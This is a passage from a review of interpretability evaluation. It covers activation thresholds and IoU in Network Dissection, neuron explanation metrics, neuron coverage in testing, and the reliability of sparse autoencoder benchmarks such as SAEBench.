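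They gave no reason for choosing 0.5%. For 0.04, they wrote that their qualitative results were "insensitive" to the threshold, because other values changed the number of detectors in each network but not the networks' ranking. They did not include the results for those other values. In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) kept both numbers and repeated the defence. A stable ranking would justify using the count to compare networks, which was its main purpose, but not saying that a particular neuron detects water.

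Bau and colleagues did test the method in two other ways. In the first test, they showed people the 15 image patches that activated a neuron most and asked whether a label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. However, the raters saw only these patches, so they couldn't tell whether the label also fitted images that left the neuron inactive.

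In the second test, a control, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced each neuron with a mixture of all of them. The rotated layer contained the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If almost any direction could pass the two cut-offs, the count would have stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the count measures something about individual neurons, even though the cut-offs are arbitrary.

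### From a choice to a convention

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) adopted the 0.5% cut-off for image networks, introducing it with the word "Following" and a citation of Bau and colleagues. They also studied a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. For that model, they counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above 0, and kept only neurons that were active on at least 5% of the examples. The neurons they kept were therefore active on at least ten times as large a share of inputs as the neurons in the image networks.

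The main change in "Compositional Explanations of Neurons" was to let an explanation combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A search program builds these formulas step by step and keeps the ones with the highest IoU. Across the 512 neurons in the studied layer of an image network, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas with up to ten concepts. Some increase is expected because a longer formula has more ways to fit the data.

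One neuron passed the old test with the wrong label. The closest available single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, which was high enough for the neuron to count as a bullring detector. A formula with ten concepts reached 0.17 by adding volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and others, and excluding football fields. Mu and Andreas concluded that the neuron detects sports fields in general.

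They also found that a high IoU can mean different things in different models. In the image network, predictions were more accurate when neurons with a high IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language model they were less accurate (−0.60). The concepts available for the language model were mostly single words and parts of speech, so a neuron that matched one closely was probably using a shortcut, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

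Mu and Andreas then used some of the formulas to predict the effect of changing an input, which is better evidence than a higher IoU. One neuron that contributed to the class "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks. Mu and Andreas selected these examples, and they warned against treating the explanations in general as causal proof.

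By 2023, researchers "conventionally" set the cut-off at 0.5%, according to La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco's *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, which called this level arbitrary and ad hoc. IoU has lasted even longer as the quantity to maximize. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the usual search may miss the formula with the highest IoU and presents a method that is certain to find it. This solves a real problem with the search, but how much the best-scoring formula tells us about a neuron still depends on how informative IoU is.

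### Below the top half percent

La Rosa and colleagues asked what neurons respond to at lower activations. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, and searched for the best formula with up to three concepts in each. They also measured how often the network's prediction changed when they masked the activations in a range. These are their results for the last layer of ResNet18, a convolutional network trained to recognize scenes:

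| Activations | Mean IoU | Ranges with only default labels | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | not reported | 12.9% |

The lowest activation range has by far the highest IoU, but its labels are mostly formulas like "black OR blue OR grey", which recur across many neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks, every range got labels of this kind. They called these default labels, because the search returns them when activations are random. IoU is therefore highest where activations are least informative about any concept. Large areas of activation overlap easily with large areas of colour, so it makes no sense to compare IoU scores between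 ranges of very different sizes.

This result partly supports Bau and colleagues, because a high cut-off excludes the activations that have no specific label. But it also excludes ranges 3 and 4, which almost never have default labels and whose removal changes nearly as many predictions. Removing the top 0.5% of activations changes as many predictions as removing whole ranges that probably contain many more activations, so each of the top activations may matter more. Masking puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, so the percentages are only a rough guide to importance.

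Looking at lower activation ranges can change the interpretation of a neuron. One neuron responded to streets in every range, in more specific settings as its activation rose. Another had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Mu and Andreas had judged 31% of a sample of 128 neurons to be polysemantic, or responsive to unrelated concepts. La Rosa and colleagues inspected the same number of neurons across all five ranges and judged about 85% to be polysemantic. They expected an increase, since a neuron now counted as polysemantic unless its labels were related across every range, and they warned that the judgments were subjective. Even so, whether most neurons have one meaning can depend on the cut-off.

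Moving the cut-off also changes which types of concept are assigned to neurons. As La Rosa and colleagues lowered it, more neurons got colour labels and fewer got object labels. Colours and objects cover similar areas on average, so this shift does not seem to come from larger active areas favouring larger concepts, an explanation they considered.

### The same neuron in four datasets

A cut-off can be even stricter than 0.5%. Researchers who study language models often read only the ten or twenty texts that activate a neuron most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. They found a different pattern in each of three datasets, and any one of these patterns would have looked like a clear answer on its own. Among about 164,000 questions from Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of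 songs. Among Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Two annotators read each set without knowing whether it contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of neurons), or random sentences. These are the shares in which both annotators found a pattern:

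| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't just imagining the patterns they reported. But random directions yielded patterns as often as neurons did, and neurons averaged about 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets.

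Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar internal vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be near each other and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the vector space, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets. A neuron's top ten sentences can therefore share a topic because they come from the same region, even if the neuron doesn't represent that topic.

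This seems to contradict the rotation experiment, in which random directions did much worse than neurons, but the two studies used different models and tests. Bau and colleagues required each neuron to match a concept from a fixed list across a whole dataset, while Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted any pattern in ten sentences, which is a much easier requirement to meet. Neurons in image networks may also be more meaningful than the ones in BERT's last layer.

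The practical recommendation was to use several datasets. That would have exposed the problem with neuron 221, but agreement between datasets doesn't prove that a description is correct, because the top examples from every dataset leave out inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

### Testing the scores with wrong labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed why this omission matters. Imagine a neuron that responds to pets, and six pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It is active on the first three. Here are three ways to score possible descriptions:

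| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of active inputs that fit the description, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron. For a neuron that responds to pets, only IoU singles out "pet" as the best description. Recall gives "animal" a perfect score because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, and precision gives "dog" a perfect score because every dog activates it.

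Showing people a neuron's top examples and asking whether a description fits them amounts to measuring recall. This is practical because people have to label only the few inputs that activate the neuron, but it can't show that a description is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human raters that had used one of the scores they recommended.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks, inspired by the randomization tests for saliency maps. Both start with a neuron and its correct concept, or the best available one. The missing labels test deletes about half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. A valid score should fall in both cases. They counted only falls of more than 0.001.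 A metric passed if its score fell for over 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

They ran the tests on image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. In a further experiment, they used neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's output layer, and checked whether each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The table shows some of the results, with the first two columns covering real models:

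| Metric | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Ranking of known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

AUC measures how well the concept's scores separate active inputs from inactive ones. Of the 18 metrics, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve. Two were borderline and the rest failed. Most failures occurred because neurons are inactive on most inputs. For example, suppose a neuron is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000 and its description is perfect. Deleting half the positive labels causes 5 errors, so accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while IoU falls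 from 1 to 0.5.

The last row of the table shows that a good formula can fail because of the sample it is applied to. Correlation passes on a random sample of inputs, but fails when half of the sample consists of the inputs that activate the neuron most. Researchers have often used samples like this to save money when computing automatic explanation scores for language models, including scores for sparse autoencoders. Correcting for the unequal sampling would solve the problem.

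IoU therefore did well eight years after Bau and colleagues adopted it, but their cut-offs were less well supported. Oikarinen and colleagues usually chose the activation cut-off for each metric by trying several values on a small set of neurons, and they did not test whether 0.04 is a sensible minimum. They suggested that correlation ranks known neurons better than IoU because converting activations to "active" and "inactive" loses information and no single cut-off suits every neuron.

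As Oikarinen and colleagues emphasized, passing these tests is necessary for a good metric but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passed, for instance, but changes a lot if a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations. The neurons with known functions may also differ from those in hidden layers. All 18 metrics concern the inputs that activate a neuron, so even a perfect score does not show how the neuron affects the output.

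### Neuron coverage

Software engineers adopted activation thresholds for a different purpose, to measure how thoroughly they had tested a neural network. When they test an ordinary program, they often measure code coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests cover. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input, as *RobOT* (2021) explains.

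If a set of photographs activates 6 of a network's 10 neurons, coverage is 60%. Adding an image of random noise that activates two more raises it to 80%. This doesn't necessarily make the tests better, since the network may never have to process such an image.

DeepXplore generated test inputs by searching jointly for high coverage and for disagreements between similar networks. Its inputs had 34.4% higher coverage on average than the same number of random inputs, and retraining on them raised accuracy by up to 3%. The higher coverage shows that the program can increase the metric, and the accuracy gain shows that the inputs were useful, but that gain could have come from the search for disagreements. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised a similar objection. In its preliminary experiments, the faults that earlier studies had credited to high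 coverage seemed to come from the search for adversarial inputs (inputs altered to make a network fail).

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier work had only implicitly assumed that higher neuron coverage makes a set of tests better. They tested this assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* To raise coverage on purpose, they took existing methods for generating adversarial inputs and added a term that rewarded more varied activations. Higher coverage led to *fewer* detected defects, less natural inputs and predictions that favoured some classes over others.

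In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on the generated inputs. The networks' quality did not rise with coverage, and a coverage-guided method was less effective than a standard gradient-based attack. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated the cycle of generating tests and retraining in a way closer to how developers work, and confirmed that quality does not increase steadily with coverage.

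Few interpretability metrics have been independently tested as much as neuron coverage. This may be partly because engineers can check its usefulness by counting defects and measuring accuracy after retraining. Claims about what neurons represent are harder to check because nobody has a list of what the neurons in a large network represent.

### Are neurons more interpretable than researchers believed?

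In 2017, Zhou and colleagues concluded that networks' internal representations were "more interpretable than previously thought", based partly on the number of detectors that passed the two cut-offs. Several papers from 2026 make similar claims about language models but rely mostly on a different kind of evidence.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each position separately between the attention steps. Many researchers had stopped explaining models in terms of these neurons and instead used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model chooses a singular or plural verb. When a model is given a city and has to name the capital of its state, small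 groups of neurons represent the intermediate step, and changing their activations changes the answer.

This evidence comes from interventions, so it avoids the problem with top examples and covers the effect on the output, which Oikarinen and colleagues left out. But it supports the claim that a behaviour depends on few neurons, which doesn't mean that each neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that matters for verbs may do unrelated things in other texts.

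*Sparse Transformer* (2026) claims that the neurons in its model are highly monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one concept. The claim is based on an automatic explanation score of 0.866. Only a few neurons per layer can be active at once in this model, so the result is not evidence about the neurons in ordinary models.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work on an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which short descriptions of neurons predict their strong activations. Like the top 0.5% of activations in image networks, these are only part of what a neuron does, and the descriptions could be wrong about the rest.

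## Do the standard sparse autoencoder benchmarks measure feature quality?

One neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead look for concepts as directions in the space of activations. They assume that each concept has its own direction, that there are many more directions than neurons, and that only a few concepts are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to recover these directions. Nobody knows the correct directions in a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by scores that are easy to compute and use those scores to decide which designs to develop further.

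### How an SAE works

An SAE takes the activation vector *x* from one layer of a model and computes

*h* = ReLU(*Ax* + *a*) and *x̂* = *Dh* + *d*.

The encoder first turns *x* into a much longer list *h* of mostly zeros. Each entry in *h* is the activation of one latent. The decoder then multiplies each activation by its latent's direction (a column of *D*) and adds the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. In the basic design, training minimizes the squared length of *x* − *x̂* plus *λ* times the sum of the entries in *h*. The second term pushes the SAE to use few latents.

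Suppose *x* is (3.1, 3.9) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two latents can reproduce *x* exactly with activations of 3.1 and 3.9, for a sparsity penalty of 7*λ*. The third latent alone, with an activation of 5, gives (3, 4), which has a squared error of 0.02 and a penalty of 5*λ*. If *λ* is 0.1, the total losses are 0.70 and 0.52, so training favours the single latent. Researchers hope that directions which allow fewer latents to reconstruct the input are also the ones the model uses for its concepts.

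Two scores come directly from this objective. L0 is the average number of active latents. Explained variance is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Some researchers also report loss recovered, which measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next token survives when *x̂* replaces *x*. A score of 0 means that using *x̂* is no better than replacing *x* with zeros.

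These scores measure how well the training succeeded, not whether the latents mean anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, an infinitely large SAE with one active latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly, for instance by giving every activation vector its own latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. Rewarding sparsity can also distort latents through what researchers call feature absorption. A latent for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them but ignore the rest, because more specific latents already cover those words and the SAE can use one fewer active latent each time.

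### Scoring explanations and concepts

Automatic explanation scores, often called autointerp, address meaning more directly. One language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements". A second model then uses only that description to predict when the latent is active. There are several ways to score the predictions:

- In simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023, the second model predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation with the real activations.
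- In detection, it decides which texts activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the latent.

Paulo and colleagues proposed detection and fuzzing in 2024, partly because simulation is expensive. The cheaper scores usually rely on test sets that mix activating texts with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such test sets can fail to expose a description that is too broad.

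Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a latent. The experimenter takes labeled texts, such as positive and negative reviews, finds the *k* latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups, and trains a linear classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with *k* = 1 means a single latent tracks the concept well.

### One suite for eight scores

Before SAEBench, most papers on new designs mainly reported reconstruction at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues thought this could hide serious problems, so they gathered eight evaluations that a single script can run. Besides reconstruction, automatic explanation and sparse probing, the suite includes:

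| Evaluation | Question |
|---|---|
| Absorption | Does a latent for a first letter miss words that other latents have taken over? |
| RAVEL | Can an edit to the latents move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French? |
| Unlearning | Can suppressing some latents remove knowledge of biology and leave other knowledge intact? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | If a classifier of professions has learned to rely on gender, does switching off the gender latents correct it? |
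| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does switching off the latents for one profession damage only the classifier for that profession? |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that those that reconstructed activations well did not reliably do well on other evaluations. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, in which small groups of latents must reconstruct the activations on their own before larger groups add detail. On Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, it reconstructed activations somewhat worse than the best designs but led on five of the eight evaluations at typical levels of sparsity.

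Karvonen and colleagues reported the suite's limits. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, and sparse probing distinguished poorly between the SAE designs. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared. They attributed this to weaker concepts in that model, but acknowledged that it raised questions about the metrics. They also advised against combining the eight results into one score.

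SAEBench was therefore a response to an unvalidated default, and it soon became a default itself. David Chanin, one of its co-authors, calls it the de facto standard. He observes that researchers often justify new designs by small differences in these scores, and that others build on the winner. Any errors in the scores would then accumulate.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

One way to test a score is to compute it on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 latents from each SAE, mainly with fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

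They also ran a control in which each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the latents in the random models respond to specific tokens. A transformer with random weights still receives the same vector each time "Tuesday" appears, and some trace of that vector survives in later layers. An SAE can learn a latent that detects this trace, and "the word Tuesday" correctly describes that latent.

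Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. The SAEs therefore differed in a way that the explanation score did not reflect.

Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the randomization check for saliency maps also applies here. A high score for a random model may be correct because its latents are easy to describe. The score can validly measure how predictable a latent is without being valid evidence that the model has learned a concept. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title more accurately attributes the problem to the metrics. Heap and colleagues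 say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

The result also has exceptions. The gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest Pythia model, and a 2023 study of one-layer transformers had found that explanation scores separated the two well.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true directions were known. They generated 100-dimensional vectors by adding up random directions from a list of 3,200, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four SAE designs with as many latents as there were directions (3,200) and an L0 of 20, and counted a direction as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 with it.

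When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9%. The recovered directions were nearly all among the most common. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the others.

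When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the task was solvable. BatchTopK's result shows that explained variance can be high when most latents are wrong. It doesn't establish that real SAEs miss 90% of a model's concepts, because nobody knows whether those concepts look like independent random directions.

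### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models and prevented parts of each SAE from learning:

- Frozen decoder: each latent keeps the random direction it started with, while the encoder learns when to activate it.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what each latent responds to. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

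If the scores measured learned features, they argued, an ordinary SAE should clearly beat all three. In their headline comparison, the frozen versions got 0.87 on automatic explanation, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing. On editing facts with RAVEL they were slightly ahead, with 0.73 against 0.72. The full results for one design, BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, look less even:

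| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The headline figures for probing and editing come from different frozen versions of the SAE. The frozen decoder nearly matches the ordinary SAE on probing but does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite. Across two models and three layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the frozen versions match ordinary SAEs, although the gaps are often smaller than a benchmark user would expect.

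One result from Llama 3 8B is stronger evidence against the editing score than any of the headline figures. A frozen SAE on that model had an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing, so it had apparently failed completely. It still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. This is probably because the score averages two parts, whether the edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5.

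### Is the soft-frozen decoder a fair control?

The soft-frozen decoder produces the most striking results, but it is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction is 0.8 times that starting direction plus 0.6 times a direction at right angles to it, and training can set the second direction freely. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any concept. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in absolute value.

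Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given concept lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but not a partial one. They also tried stricter limits, including one that required decoder directions to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with their random starting directions. This still allows a cosine of about 0.3 with a concept, and the editing score was 0.68. The score was 0.56 when the decoder stayed fixed at the same kind of random start. The little that the decoder learned seems to have helped with editing.

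They chose 0.8 because many directions in an ordinary SAE were still about that close to their starting points after 10% of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86. The soft-frozen version therefore resembles a partly trained SAE more than a random one.

Explanation scores and probing have a different problem. They depend only on when latents are active, so neither uses the decoder's directions after training. The encoder determines when latents are active, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant control. It did worse, with a probing accuracy of 0.64 and only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on explanation.

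Chanin (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, using a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B and two damaged copies of it. In one copy, each latent got another latent's decoder direction. In the other, all the weights were random, and a threshold kept the number of active latents the same.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
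| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automatic explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

All five scores are lower for the fully random SAE, so they can be used to identify an SAE that has learned nothing. But the probing and explanation scores can't be used to identify a decoder that is entirely wrong. These two scores are also high enough for random weights that someone without this comparison might mistake a meaningless SAE for a mediocre one.

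### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

The damaged SAEs were a side experiment in a larger audit of six SAEBench scores (Chanin counted a newer variant of sparse probing separately). The audit repeated each evaluation with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared them with the ground truth in synthetic data.

Karvonen and colleagues required every metric to be deterministic, so the same seed gives the same result. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, with a different seed each time. The last column below shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to establish a difference.

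| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic explanation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable gap is almost as large as the score. By the table's standard, Korznikov and colleagues' gap of 0.03 on one-latent probing would be too small to establish with single runs, though they averaged three runs and used different SAEs.

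Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. An SAE should generally improve with training, and reconstruction did improve steadily. But SCR and TPP scores measured by switching off 500 latents got worse as training went on. At the usual setting of ten latents, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, while TPP rose. A researcher who relied on SCR could have concluded that training was damaging these SAEs.

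Chanin also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, which is closer to the choices researchers usually face. With three training runs per version, the versions differed by clearly more than chance on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, including SCR with ten latents, a different version scored best in each set of runs. Researchers who trained each version only once could have reported any of those winners as an improvement.

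The synthetic data contained 16,384 known directions, some arranged in hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it and measured how closely their latents matched the true directions. Sparse probing scores correlated fairly well with this measure, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks the SAEs could be expected to handle. TPP with ten latents had a correlation of about zero. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse with 500.

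Chanin also built a perfect SAE directly from the true directions. SCR with ten latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The paper doesn't settle why, but the scoring procedure may be the reason. If a perfect SAE represents gender with one latent, switching off the ten latents most associated with gender removes that one and nine others that the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads gender over ten latents loses less of what the classifier needs. The penalty grows with the number of latents switched off, which would also explain the reversal at 500.

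Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which led on five evaluations, including these two. Karvonen and colleagues had singled out SCR, along with absorption, for showing especially clear differences between designs, but that didn't make it a valid metric. Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption, though Chanin didn't audit that score because it diagnoses one particular fault.

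The best-performing score was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing added to SAEBench after publication. It uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation. It had very little noise, separated different designs well and improved as the SAEs trained. However, it did not separate the similar Matryoshka SAEs well, and shuffling the decoder left the score unchanged at 0.881. It reliably measures the encoder, but evaluating the decoder requires another score.

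### The same latent, scored twice

The average automatic explanation score over 1,000 latents looks stable in Chanin's table, with a standard deviation of 0.004. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines whether individual latents keep their scores when a researcher changes details of the procedure that shouldn't matter much.

They used the intraclass correlation, which is

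variance between latents ÷ (variance between latents + variance within latents).

The variance within latents comes from scoring the same latent under different conditions. If the variance between latents is 0.03 and the variance within them is 0.01, the intraclass correlation is 0.75, which researchers usually call good. If the two variances are swapped, the correlation is 0.25, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores vary no more between latents than within them.

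van der Ben and colleagues changed the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they tested purity, which measures whether a latent's strong activations are limited to the described concept. Each cell gives the results for Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B, a larger open model.

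| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model writing descriptions | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of descriptions | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

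The second row is the most worrying, because there is no reason to prefer one random draw over another. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as two random selections would. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" latents for further study may be picking ones that scored well by chance.

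Low values in the first row are partly legitimate, since a latent for programming terms should look different on Wikipedia and on computer code. But scores also changed a lot between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text. Fuzzing was poor in every row, and Heap and colleagues used it as their main score when comparing trained and random transformers. But they averaged it over many latents and got similar results with detection, so their conclusion doesn't rest on fuzzing alone.

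In a separate analysis, van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much of the total variance came from each source. For every score on both models, the choices about procedure together contributed more than the SAE's design. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

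If the three designs compared really are about equally interpretable, design would explain little of the variance even in an excellent score, so a low percentage for design would not show that the score is poor. The percentages also come from one layer per model and at most 267 latents per condition. They do support caution about comparing explanation scores between papers that used different texts or models. A comparison within one paper that uses the same procedure and averages over many latents is more reliable, as Chanin's low noise figure suggests.

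### Better than other SAEs, or better than simpler methods?

Most of these scores compare SAEs with each other, so even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that the best SAE is useful. SAEBench includes one non-SAE baseline for sparse probing, which uses single entries of the model's activation vector and reached an accuracy of 0.65. Single SAE latents clearly beat it, but this baseline is weak because nobody expects one entry to represent a concept.

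SAEs have often performed worse than other methods. Chanin summarizes several such results, including a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy. The sae-probes score comes from that study. Another group found that prompting and simple differences between average activations steered models better than SAEs did.

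Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025 on a safety-related probing task, and announced in the title of its report that it was "deprioritising" SAE research. Arthur Conmy, Callum McDougall and Neel Nanda worked on both the report and SAEBench. A classifier that uses the whole activation vector can beat a latent that represents a real concept, so losing to logistic regression doesn't prove that an SAE's latents are wrong. But it does mean that a higher SAEBench score isn't by itself a reason to choose an SAE over a simpler tool.

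## How far do circuit scores depend on the experimenter's choices?

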